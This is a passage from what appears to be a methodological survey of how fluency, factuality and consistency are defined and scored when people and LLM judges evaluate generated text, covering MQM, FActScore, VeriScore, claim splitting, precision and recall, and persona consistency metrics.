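Researchers often stop a model after a fixed amount of text, which can leave the last sentence unfinished. Anand and colleagues and Garces Arias and colleagues both tell raters to ignore this, but one of the sample questions in the 2020 survey is whether the response is a complete sentence. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) measures fluency with a classifier instead of a rubric. The classifier was trained on sentences labelled as linguistically acceptable or not, and text normally counts as fluent if it scores at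 least 0.95 out of 1. Researchers can't instruct the classifier to ignore an unfinished sentence, so it would probably penalise one unless they trimmed it first.

**Dialect.** A text can be fluent but in the wrong variety of a language for its readers. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) found that about 60% of translations from English into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators and language models both had instructions to give zero for the wrong variety. The humans did so almost unanimously, with an alpha above 0.90, but the models gave these translations high scores, and their alpha with the humans was negative.

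Those scores were for overall quality. A prompt about fluency alone would probably make the problem worse, because good Standard Arabic is fluent by most definitions. If the variety of Arabic matters, the definition of fluency has to specify it.

### Whether counting errors can define fluency

Settling more cases doesn't guarantee a complete definition of fluency. If Belz and colleagues are right that fluency is a matter of goodness instead of correctness, no list of errors can fully define it.

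Translation researchers use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators highlight each error, choose a category for it, and mark it as major or minor, rather than giving a fluency score. The translation's score is the sum of the penalties, usually 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation. A translation with one major mistranslation, two minor awkward phrases and a misplaced comma gets 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1, where lower is better.

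In the version that Almaghout and colleagues used, the fluency errors are:

- punctuation
- spelling, including capitalisation
- grammar
- register, such as pronouns that are too informal
- inconsistency, meaning different translations of the same word or phrase within a text

Awkward phrasing belongs to a separate category, style. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), which uses a scheme inspired by MQM, combines fluency and style into one category, "Fluency/Style". The fluency penalty in the example above is therefore 0.1 when the categories are separate and 2.1 when they are combined.

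Almaghout and colleagues' version has no category for repetition or for poor flow between sentences, although an annotator could file these under "awkward" or "other". It also gives no credit for good writing, so two error-free translations both score zero even if one is a pleasure to read and the other only acceptable.

MQM makes some aspects of fluency countable, but annotators still have to use judgement. For example, a phrase is "awkward" if it is accurate and grammatical but its style is inappropriate, and annotators have to decide what is inappropriate.

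### How far annotators agree on fluency errors

Almaghout and colleagues measured how often annotators marked overlapping passages with the same category. They used F1, a score that runs from 0 (no matches) to 1 (every mark matches). They had two datasets, one with two language pairs from a 2023 translation competition and one with web pages in 70 language pairs.

| Error category | Agreement between humans, 2 language pairs | Agreement between humans, 70 language pairs |
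|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation (for comparison) | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Spelling | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Inconsistency | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Register | 0.00 | 0.05 |

All of these figures are low, and differences in taste alone don't explain them. Annotators agreed about as well on awkwardness as on grammar, and spelling is hardly a matter of taste. Most likely, people overlook different small errors in texts that typically run to well over a hundred words. They may also put the same problem in different categories.

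If people mostly overlook errors, showing them someone else's annotations should help them agree. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that agreement did rise, even between separate groups of raters, when raters corrected an existing set of annotations. But a few raters trusted the existing annotations too much. One English–German rater kept 78.8% of the false errors that the researchers had planted.

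Language models did worse than people in most categories. On minor errors in the competition data, human annotators agreed with one another at an F1 of 0.33, while the four models agreed with the humans at between 0.12 and 0.17. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were well behind the best available by the time the paper appeared in October 2026, so the gap may be smaller now.

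People can agree very well on fluency when the differences are large, because telling broken text from natural text doesn't require a subtle definition. For *ContextBench* (2025), five annotators rated 80 passages from 0 (completely unnatural or incoherent) to 5 (perfectly natural), and the passages covered the whole range. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, was 0.95 for the average of all five annotators, which implies about 0.79 for one annotator alone, still a high figure. The ratings also closely tracked how predictable each passage was to a separate language model, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

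### Whether fluency still separates models

Current models rarely produce broken text in major languages, so a definition based on obvious errors will give most of them nearly the same score. Such a definition is still useful for detecting when a change has damaged a model's writing. Anand and colleagues tried to make models sound less like AI by removing part of their internal activity. An essay from the normal version of Llama 3.1 8B got 5 for fluency, while a matched essay from the altered version got 2 and included phrases such as "we can't be the same like them". Fluency scores are also likely to differ between models in languages and dialects for which they have little training data.

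The remaining differences between good systems are mostly small. Almaghout and colleagues point out that minor errors increasingly decide which of several closely matched translation systems is best. Language models are worst at finding these minor errors.

*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that such differences are real. It splits the MQM scores from a 2024 translation competition into accuracy and fluency. Among weaker systems, those with higher accuracy also tended to have higher fluency, but among the best systems, they tended to have lower fluency. The system from Unbabel, a translation company, led on automatic metrics and scored well on accuracy, but it did less well on fluency, and human raters preferred other systems. These systems are two years old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

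Flamich and colleagues argue that some trade-off between accuracy and natural wording is almost unavoidable in translation. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" says that a teacher is nice and that she is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but leaves out her sex, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd.

They also propose a formal definition of naturalness that doesn't rely on a list of errors:

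N = −D(Q, R)

Q is the distribution of the texts a system produces, R is the distribution of texts in a reference collection, and D measures the distance between them. D is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a system is perfectly natural if nobody could tell its output as a whole from the reference collection. A system that ignored its input and returned random sentences from the collection would also be perfectly natural, so accuracy needs a separate score.

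This definition is exact, but the evaluator has to choose the reference collection, and what counts as natural would differ greatly between legal contracts and text messages. The definition also applies only to a system's whole output, not to single sentences. If a model began every summary with the same phrase, each summary could be flawless while the set as a whole was unlike anything people write. An LLM judge that scores one summary at a time could not detect this.

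## Factuality

A text is factual if what it says is true, regardless of where the writer got the information. SummEval's consistency score measures whether a summary agrees with its source, so a summary that repeats an error in the source can get full marks for consistency and still not be factual.

Scoring a whole paragraph for factuality takes several decisions that the one-line definition doesn't settle. Factuality still looks easier to define than fluency, because raters can argue about whether a sentence flows, while a claim such as "Marie Curie died in Paris" is either true or false. She died in the French Alps, so this claim is false.

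### What the definition leaves open

Some claims are true only at certain times. "Marie Curie was born in Poland" is true on today's map, but Warsaw, her birthplace, belonged to the Russian Empire when she was born in 1867. "The company has 400 employees" can be true when a model writes it and false when a judge checks it a month later. Evidence can also be out of date. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked some biographies against a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, which can't support claims about later events.

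Other sentences make no claim that anyone could check. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort statements into verifiable ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower in Paris measures around 324 meters in height", unverifiable ones, such as "Vanilla is the best flavor", and ambiguous ones, which lack a date or some other detail that a researcher would need to check them. "Employees have 52 days to accept" is ambiguous because it doesn't identify the employees or the offer.

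This filter rejected between 6 and 85 of the 100 statements taken from each of 14 datasets for testing fact-checking models, with an average of about 45. The filter was strict by design and received each statement without its context, so the true share of uncheckable statements is probably lower.

An evaluation can skip opinions or count them as unsupported. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) skips them, along with advice and fiction. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) does not skip opinions. One "error" in its data is a sentence calling the actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements heroic. A search-based model had copied the sentence from Wikipedia without marking it as a quotation from a Guardian writer. Skipping opinions seems better, since no evidence could settle them. But a judge should check the claim that a Guardian writer called his achievements heroic, because that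 claim is factual.

Nobody can yet check a prediction such as "The bridge will open in 2028", but anyone can check a statement that the council expects it to open then.

Read literally, a hedged claim such as "Coffee may reduce the risk of stroke" is one that almost nothing could refute. If judges accept such claims automatically, a model can raise its score by hedging everything. If they ignore the hedge and check whether coffee does reduce the risk, they penalise appropriate caution. The most sensible test is whether the evidence justifies the level of confidence, but this is harder to judge, and the judges in the earlier experiment on scientific claims usually didn't notice when "may" had been deleted.

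### Scoring a text claim by claim

A single verdict on a whole text isn't very informative, because most long texts are partly right. Even single sentences are often mixed. Min and colleagues found both supported and unsupported information in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. Their method, FActScore, therefore scores much smaller units. It follows all the steps below except the second, which later methods added:

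1. **Split the text into claims.** Each should contain one piece of information.
2. **Make each claim stand alone.** "She died there in 1934" becomes "Marie Curie died in Paris in 1934".
3. **Retrieve evidence,** for example from Wikipedia or a web search.
4. **Label each claim** as supported or not supported by that evidence.
5. **Average the labels.**

The result is factual precision:

P = S / T

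where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. A system's score is the average precision of its responses. FActScore leaves out responses in which the system declines to answer.

Min and colleagues checked model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. Human annotators found that Wikipedia supported, on average, 42.5% of the claims in a biography by InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity AI, which could search the web. These systems are now outdated, but the method still depends on the assumptions that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they meet these conditions fairly well.

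SAFE, a method from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps to clear up vague references and remove irrelevant claims. Song and colleagues objected that the relevance step also removed claims worth checking, and that SAFE extracted useless ones such as "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and processes each sentence alongside its neighbours, so it can replace pronouns with names during extraction. In 93% of comparisons, human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's.

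### How splitting changes the score

Suppose a model writes this paragraph, in which the only mistake is "Paris":

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, Pierre, and Henri Becquerel. She died in Paris in 1934.

VeriScore's instructions ask for claims that describe a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. FActScore's ask for one piece of information per claim. Both are reasonable, and they could lead to these two splits:

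| Sentence | One claim per event | One claim per detail |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 1 of 1 supported | 2 of 2 supported (Warsaw, 1867) |
| Nobel Prize | 1 of 1 supported | 5 of 5 supported (physics, 1903, shared with Pierre, shared with Becquerel, Pierre was her husband) |
| Death | 0 of 1 supported | 1 of 2 supported (1934 but not Paris) |
| **Factual precision** | **2/3 = 67%** | **8/9 = 89%** |

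Whether claims are counted as events or as details can also change which text scores higher. A second model writes, "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. She had two daughters. She taught at the Sorbonne. She died in Paris." This text scores 3/4, or 75%, either way, so it is more factual than the first text if claims are events and less factual if they are details.

Splitting text into very small claims can also count the same information several times. SAFE extracted four claims from one sentence about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house weren't a museum, that one mistake would count three times. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting claims in FActScore's style made a fact-checking model more accurate on three of four datasets, but worse on all four at ranking supported claims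 above unsupported ones.

Some sentences shouldn't be split into separate claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. The sentence claims a connection between the impeachment and later practice, and splitting it would lose that connection.

Making claims stand alone can cause errors too. *TriQua* (2026), which compares several splitting methods, notes that one sometimes added information that wasn't in the original text. If a text says only "Curie won the prize", and the program expands this to "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics", the text loses a point for the program's mistake. (The 1911 prize was in chemistry.)

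Even a single method doesn't always split a text into the same claims. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also checked 300 items that VeriScore had extracted as claims and agreed that 24 weren't claims. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore counted bare song titles as supported claims.

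### Why precision needs a companion

A model can get perfect precision by saying one true thing. VeriScore, like SAFE before it, therefore adds a recall term:

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims that a response needs for full recall, and F1@K is zero if no claim is supported. If K is 20, a response whose only claim is supported has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05, so its F1@K is about 0.10. A response with 30 claims, 21 of them supported, has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1, so its F1@K is about 0.82. The second response therefore has a much higher F1@K despite its lower precision.

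Amatya and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested five methods for training Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to be more factual. After training with one of them, FAITH, the model answered requests for a biography in about three words. It ranked first on precision (37%, against 35% for the untrained model) and last on F1@K (about 0.04, against 0.37).

It is also unclear how to score very short answers that contain no claims. The researchers gave these answers a precision of zero, so the FAITH model scored 10% on a set of more general questions. Excluding those answers would have raised its score to 78%.

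VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the responses of the models under test, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the study. Amatya and colleagues recalculated the untrained model's F1@K on the same biographies, using values of K from different sets of models. The score was 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29. The models' ranking didn't change, so the main risk is in comparing F1@K between papers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects K as an estimate of how much a complete answer should contain, and reports the number of supported claims instead.

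Another option is to list the facts that a good answer should include. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) retrieve documents about a question, extract facts from them and merge duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. Recall is the share of these facts that the response covers, and a weighted version gives more credit for the important ones. On LongFact, a set of questions about 38 topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest precision (28.6%) and the highest recall (44.4%) of six small or older models. It wrote about eight claims for every fact on the list.

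This measures completeness better than a fixed K does, but a judge must decide when a response covers a fact. *LongRecall* (2025) points out that a response may cover a fact only through several statements taken together, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of statements.

Including recall also changes what the score measures. A response that makes one true claim and stops is unhelpful but not false, and a combined score can't distinguish between those faults. Min and colleagues recommended reporting precision alongside the number of facts per response and the share of questions that the model declined to answer. That seems better than combining them, because precision still measures only how much of what the model said is true.

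Neither precision nor F1@K penalizes padding. When one of Amatya and colleagues' trained models was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, its response contained a statement that it had no information about him, followed by an explanation of what garden designers do. The factual part of its training reward was 0.93 out of 1. All of this padding was true, so a judge that grades only factuality would be right to accept it, and relevance needs a separate score.

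### Which evidence decides

In practice, every judge compares a claim with some evidence rather than directly with the world. Min and colleagues make this part of their definition. They hold that a claim's truth should depend on a source the reader trusts, so they ask only whether that source supports the claim.

The source used to check claims can affect a factuality score more than the choice of model does. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. The untrained Llama model's precision fell from 35% with web search to 14% with Wikipedia. The models that wrote full-length answers differed by at most 7 points with either source, and the order of the models changed between sources. Jafari and colleagues measured 8% precision for the same Llama model on biographies of a different set of people, using Wikipedia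 passages as evidence.

Most of this gap must come from true or plausible claims that an article leaves out. Min and colleagues describe a biography that said Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*. An annotator who had looked only at Arbore's Wikipedia page marked the claim as unsupported, but Wikipedia's article about the newspaper confirms it.

A lack of evidence for a claim can still suggest that the claim is false. The same system credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her. The annotators reasonably treated this as a sign that the claim was wrong. This inference works for famous films but is much weaker for people with short biographies.

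### How datasets label claims, and how often the labels are doubtful

Several methods have a label for claims that the evidence doesn't settle, but they treat these claims differently. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks long AI-written research reports, labels whole sentences instead of splitting them, and one doubtful part makes the whole sentence doubtful.

| Work | Labels | Treatment of a claim that the evidence doesn't settle |
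|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | Counts as not supported |
| Song and colleagues | Supported, contradicted, inconclusive | Counts as unsupported, like a contradicted claim |
| Seo and colleagues | Attributable, not attributable, contradictory | Counts as not attributable, like a contradictory claim |
| Jafari and colleagues | Supported, contradicted, not supported | Lowers precision, but has its own reported rate |
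| *DeepFact* | Supported, inconclusive, contradictory | Makes the whole sentence inconclusive |

These differences matter because inconclusive claims are common. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, 176 were supported (55%), 9 were contradicted (2.8%) and 135 were inconclusive. If inconclusive claims count against a text, precision is 55%. If they are left out, it is 176 out of 185, or 95%. The share of claims that were true probably lies between these figures, but the labels can't show where. A reader who sees "55% factual" could conclude that nearly half the claims were false, although the search results contradicted only 9 of them.

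Definitions also differ in how they treat conflicting evidence. *FactCorrector* (2026) counts a claim as supported if one passage clearly supports it. Song and colleagues also require that no search result contradicts it, so the same claim could be supported under one definition and inconclusive under the other.

The labels in existing datasets aren't always right, even after strict filtering. Seo and colleagues had four language models judge 1,749 statements that had passed their filter, each paired with a document. The models decided only whether the document supported the statement, a step that every claim-by-claim method must perform after retrieving evidence. The researchers then re-examined 344 cases in which a model had disagreed with the original label for reasons that seemed sound. They found 117 statements with the wrong label (6.7% of the total) and 159 that were ambiguous (9.1%).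 They warn against applying these percentages to the full datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the sample.

They sorted the ambiguous statements into four main types:

- **Contextual (38%):** the document is incomplete or indirect, for instance if it gives only a surname and the statement gives a full name.
- **Linguistic (30%):** the wording has more than one reading. A betting company said of an offensive tweet that it was a joke and that it had meant no offence, and the statement says that the company apologised.
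- **Knowledge (20%):** the reader needs a fact from outside the document, such as which phonetic symbol stands for the Spanish "ñ".
- **Numerical (10%):** the answer depends on rounding, as when the document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000.

Cleaning the data changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt, scored highest on the cleaned data, at 88.7 out of 100. o1 is now about two years old, and current models probably do better on the clear cases.

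Results on the ambiguous cases are harder to interpret. The models scored very poorly, with o1 at 9.4 without examples, well below what guessing would achieve. This is partly because the researchers could include a statement only if some model had disagreed with its original label. The agreement between o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is better evidence, at 85% on the clear cases and 69% on the ambiguous ones. A more capable model won't settle whether "it was a joke" is an apology, because the answer depends on how broadly the evaluator means "apologise".

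### True statements that mislead

A text can leave readers with a false belief without containing a false sentence. "The mayor resigned the day after police searched her office" suggests that she resigned because of the search. The sentence is true if the events and their timing are correct, even if she resigned because of an illness that the writer knew about. A method that checks each claim separately would check the resignation, the search and the dates, and would find no error.

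Min and colleagues give a milder example, a short biography of Mary I of England. It says that she was queen, that her father's annulment led to her exclusion from the succession, and that she lived with the humiliation of being declared illegitimate. Its precision is high, but it omits how she returned to the line of succession and took the throne. Min and colleagues accept that the boundary between precision and recall is blurry in cases like this, and that their method may not suit texts with implicit deception.

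Overstatement and omission need different treatment. An overstatement usually changes the claim itself, so the ordinary definition of factuality covers it as long as the judge checks the claim as worded. If a trial found that a drug helped some patients, "the drug cures the disease" is false. Omissions are harder to judge because the statement can be literally true. "The drug doubles the survival rate" may be accurate but leave out that survival rose from one patient in a thousand to two.

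There is a good argument for counting misleading truths as failures of factuality, since a patient who acts on the sentence about survival may be no better off than one who acts on a false one. But a judge would then have to decide what a typical reader would infer and how much context the writer owed them. Raters are likely to disagree about both, and a score that mixed these judgements with simple errors would be harder to interpret.

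Factuality should probably cover only what the text says, and misleadingness should be graded separately, with a question such as "Would someone who believed every sentence end up wrong about the main point?" Recall is a poor substitute for that question because it penalises a missing fact whether or not its absence misleads anyone. Jafari and colleagues weight facts by importance, an approach that *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) also favours, and this comes somewhat closer to measuring misleadingness.

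### Whether objective facts make factuality easy to define

The argument that factuality is the easy criterion uses "objective" in two senses. A fact is objective if it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, while Belz and colleagues call an evaluation objective if repeated measurements give the same result within some margin. Where Curie died is an objective fact, but a factuality score for her biography is repeatable in this way only if every evaluator splits the text into claims, chooses evidence and handles unsettled claims in the same way.

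Human evaluators agree fairly well when they share these choices. Two annotators following FActScore's guidelines gave the same label 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the system. Three annotators who checked the same 50 claims for Song and colleagues, using the same search results, all agreed on 82% of them. These rates are much higher than the agreement on small fluency errors in translations, though the tasks are too different to compare directly.

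Agreement was lower in Amatya and colleagues' check of 300 claims. Two annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether web results supported a claim, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50. VeriScore had accepted half of the claims and rejected the other half, so the sample probably had more difficult cases than an ordinary text would. When the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A low factuality score is therefore weaker evidence that claims are false than a high score is that they are true.

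Most of the choices that affect factuality scores are conventions that researchers can write down. An evaluation can specify that each claim covers one event, that evidence comes from the web as of a certain date, and that unsettled claims are counted separately. Worked examples may also help. They raised the scores of 11 of the 12 general-purpose models tested by Seo and colleagues, who suspect that instructions alone can't cover all the unusual cases.

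Their two prompts also had different rules. The one without examples allowed statements that the document "strongly implied", and the one with examples ruled out any statement containing information that was not in the document. On the contextually ambiguous statements, o1 accepted 87% with the first prompt and 60% with the second. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the examples, but together they changed the verdict on about a quarter of these statements while the facts stayed the same.

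Conventions can't remove all the vagueness, because ordinary claims contain words such as "successful". One biography in Min and colleagues' data listed *Zero* (2018) among an actress's successful films, and the annotators marked this as an error because the film had lost money. A rater who also counted good reviews as success would have needed different evidence and might have reached a different verdict.

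## Consistency

A definition of consistency has to specify what the output must agree with. In SummEval, a summary must agree with its source article. Other researchers use the word for texts that don't contradict themselves, chatbots that stay in character, and models that give the same answer twice. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition. Many papers defined consistency to suit their own experiment, some used a very broad definition, and some gave none.

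### Four meanings of one word

The four meanings differ in what a scorer has to see. Suppose a chatbot plays Ana, a museum guide. Because of a printing mistake, the museum's leaflet says "free entry" on the front and "entry €5" on the back. Ana has already told a visitor that entry costs €8, and the visitor now asks again. Each reply below passes one test and fails the other three. The last column shows the chatbot's reply when researchers rerun it from the same point.

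| Meaning | What the scorer must see | Reply | Reply on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithfulness:** a source supports the text | The reply and the leaflet | "Entry is free. Entry costs €5." | "Entry is free." |
| **Internal consistency:** the text doesn't contradict itself | The reply alone | "Entry costs €10." | "Entry costs €12." |
| **Conversational consistency:** the reply fits earlier turns and any assigned persona | The reply, the conversation and the persona | "Entry costs €8. The café never closes, and it closes at noon." | "Entry costs €8. The shop is always open, and it's shut on Mondays." |
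| **Stability:** the answer stays the same when someone repeats or rewords the question | Several replies to one question | "Entry costs €3, and nobody has to pay." | "Entry costs €3, and nobody has to pay." |

The faithful reply contradicts itself only because the leaflet does. If a source has no contradictions, the claims it supports can't contradict each other, so a completely faithful text is also internally consistent. Real sources sometimes do contradict themselves, and Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had to discard such passages when building *FaithBench*, a set of human-labelled summaries.

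Published names don't follow this scheme. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots that play a person. It uses "internal consistency" to mean that the chatbot doesn't contradict anything it has said in the conversation. A simulated patient fails if it denies having any drug allergies and later describes a severe reaction to penicillin. "External consistency" in the paper means agreement with real-world facts, which is factuality.

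### Conversations and personas

Researchers increasingly use chatbots as stand-ins for patients, students and survey respondents, who ought to remain the same person throughout a conversation. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, have a judge J compare two texts and return 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not. Two of their scores are:

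Prompt-to-line = (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

Line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ₌₂ minᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

P is the persona description, rₜ is the chatbot's reply at turn t, and T is the number of replies. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that fit the persona. Line-to-line consistency is the share that fit every earlier reply, because the minimum is 0 if a reply conflicts with any of them.

Comparing two replies at a time misses some contradictions. One chatbot that Kim and colleagues questioned gave the name of the spouse on its marriage certificate. It later said that this person had died in 2004, and later still that the certificate was dated June 2018. These statements contradict each other only when all three are taken together. Kim and colleagues therefore show their judge the whole conversation.

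Researchers also disagree about whether consistency includes style. Kim and colleagues leave out speaking style, preferences and personality, because real people vary in all of these and an extrovert may still like staying at home. A judge prompt in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) includes social attitude and wording. If a chatbot playing a gruff farmer gets every fact about the farm right but writes in cheerful corporate prose, it passes under Kim and colleagues' definition but could lose points under the judge prompt.

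A change of mind is harder to classify. Chatbots that play depressed patients often "recover" within a few turns, which is unrealistic, but a real patient might feel slightly better by the end of a conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may penalise justified changes. Their human raters didn't agree very well. On three kinds of conversation, pairs of raters gave the same verdict 71% to 75% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.21 to 0.26. Kappa was 0.50 for a third score, which compares answers to specific questions about the persona, so narrower questions may improve agreement.

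A chatbot can also avoid contradicting itself by evading questions. Kim and colleagues tested a model that Abdulhai and colleagues had trained to be consistent. It contradicted itself slightly less often than 63 human participants did (a non-contradiction rate of 0.96, against 0.94), but only 20% of its replies were substantive, compared with 86% of the humans'. Kim and colleagues combine the two rates into one score, which was 0.31 for the model and 0.90 for the humans. They have good reason to measure evasion, but the two rates are more informative when reported separately, as are factual precision and recall.

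### Repeated and reworded questions

A judge that sees only one answer can't score stability, because stability is a property of the system that produces the answers. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) distinguishes variation in answers caused by random sampling from variation caused by rewording the question. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), only a minority of models always chose the same answer across paraphrases of a benchmark question.

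A stability test also needs a rule for what counts as the same answer. When Kim and colleagues repeated ten questions at the end of each interview, the human participants scored slightly below perfect. This was partly because some replied "I already answered that", which the judge marked as inconsistent even though they had not changed their answers.

Stable answers can still be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning in all 15 random samples and in the model's default response. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses "self-consistency" differently, for how often a model applies a concept in the same way when generating text and when evaluating it.

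### Coherence and internal consistency

A text is internally consistent if all its sentences could be true together. It is coherent if they belong together and build on one another. Here is an invented text that is coherent but inconsistent:

> The bridge closed in March for repairs. Commuters took the ferry until the bridge reopened in June. Because the bridge had stayed open all spring, few of them noticed the work.

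This one is consistent but incoherent:

> The bridge is 300 metres long. Otters sleep in the water. The mayor was born in May.

Shuffling a text's sentences usually makes it less coherent without changing its facts, while changing one date can make it inaccurate without affecting its coherence. But the two problems can overlap. After shuffling, "she" or "then" may refer to the wrong person or time and create a contradiction. An obvious contradiction can also make a text hard to follow, so a rater could reasonably deduct points for coherence as well.

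A summary can also be coherent without following the article's order. In *Do Large Language Models understand how to be judges?*, Donati, Savino and Torroni give their judges separate definitions of coherence and "ordering", which requires a summary to follow the article's sequence. If an article opens with a verdict and then describes the crime, a chronological summary could be coherent and still score poorly on ordering. A judge needs the article to score ordering, but can score coherence from the summary alone.

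QCET lists Coherence and Internal Consistency separately, but its definition of Internal Consistency is circular, like its definition of fluency. Belz and colleagues illustrate it with a score for how similar an image is to a text. An image and a text can be dissimilar without contradicting each other, so the example doesn't make the definition much clearer.

### Faithful or true

Take a source that consists of one sentence, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and died in Paris in 1934." The place of death is wrong. Four sentences from possible summaries fill the four combinations of faithful and true:

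| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the source** | "Curie was born in Warsaw." | "Curie died in Paris." |
| **Not faithful to the source** | "Curie won two Nobel Prizes." | "Curie was born in Vienna." |

SummEval's consistency score is higher for claims in the top row, and a factuality score is higher for claims in the left column. "Curie died in the French Alps" also belongs in the bottom left, because it is true but contradicts the source. A model that silently corrects a source's mistakes therefore counts as unfaithful. This standard makes sense for readers who want to know what a document contains, but it doesn't help those who want to learn about Curie herself.

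The distinction matters a lot when the "source" is only a short model answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give the example of a question about the colour of a clear sky. The reference answer is "Blue", and a model answers "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean." The added detail is correct, but the reference doesn't support it. The researchers define two labels, each of which is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

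y_faith = 1 if the answer contains a claim c such that R ⊭ c

y_fact = 1 if the answer contains a claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific, checkable and false

R ⊨ c means that the reference R supports the claim c, R ⊭ c means that it doesn't, and ¬c is the denial of c. The cerulean answer gets 1 on y_faith and 0 on y_fact. A true claim that contradicts a mistaken reference also gets 1 on y_fact, so y_fact isn't purely about facts, despite its name.

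### How one instruction can justify opposite scores

Suppose a judge is given the Curie source, a scale from 1 to 5, and an instruction to check the "consistency" of this summary: "Curie was born in Warsaw. She won two Nobel Prizes and died in Paris." A score of 5 is defensible because the summary contradicts neither the source nor itself, but so is a much lower score, because the source doesn't mention any prizes. If consistency means agreement with the facts, the prizes are correct and the error is the claim that she died in Paris.

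Even a one-sentence definition doesn't always prevent this. Valjakka and colleagues gave several judges a prompt that defined a hallucination as any claim "not supported by, or contradicted by" the reference answer and told them not to use outside knowledge. According to the paper's error counts, GPT-5.4 flagged 778 of 900 answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 442. A human annotator, who was labelling factual correctness, flagged 401.

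GPT-5.4 seems to have applied the definition literally, which means that a reference of a few words supports almost no added detail. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently accepted many correct additions. The experiment doesn't explain why the models differed, but GPT-5.4 followed the instructions more closely, even though its verdicts matched the human's less well. Added detail was a large part of the problem. When Valjakka and colleagues removed it from a set of answers, the share of factually correct answers flagged under this prompt fell from 53% to 23%.

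### Contradictions, additions and "hallucinations"

A text can be unfaithful by contradicting its source or by adding something that the source doesn't support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates both with an article reporting that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. One summary contradicts the article by saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine, and another adds a mention of Chinese tests of a COVID-19 vaccine.

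SummEval's and Donati and colleagues' definitions both prohibit both faults. QCET separates them into two criteria, Consistency with Input, which may require only the absence of contradictions, and Absence of Additions. The summary with the Chinese tests could therefore get full marks for consistency under QCET but lose marks under SummEval.

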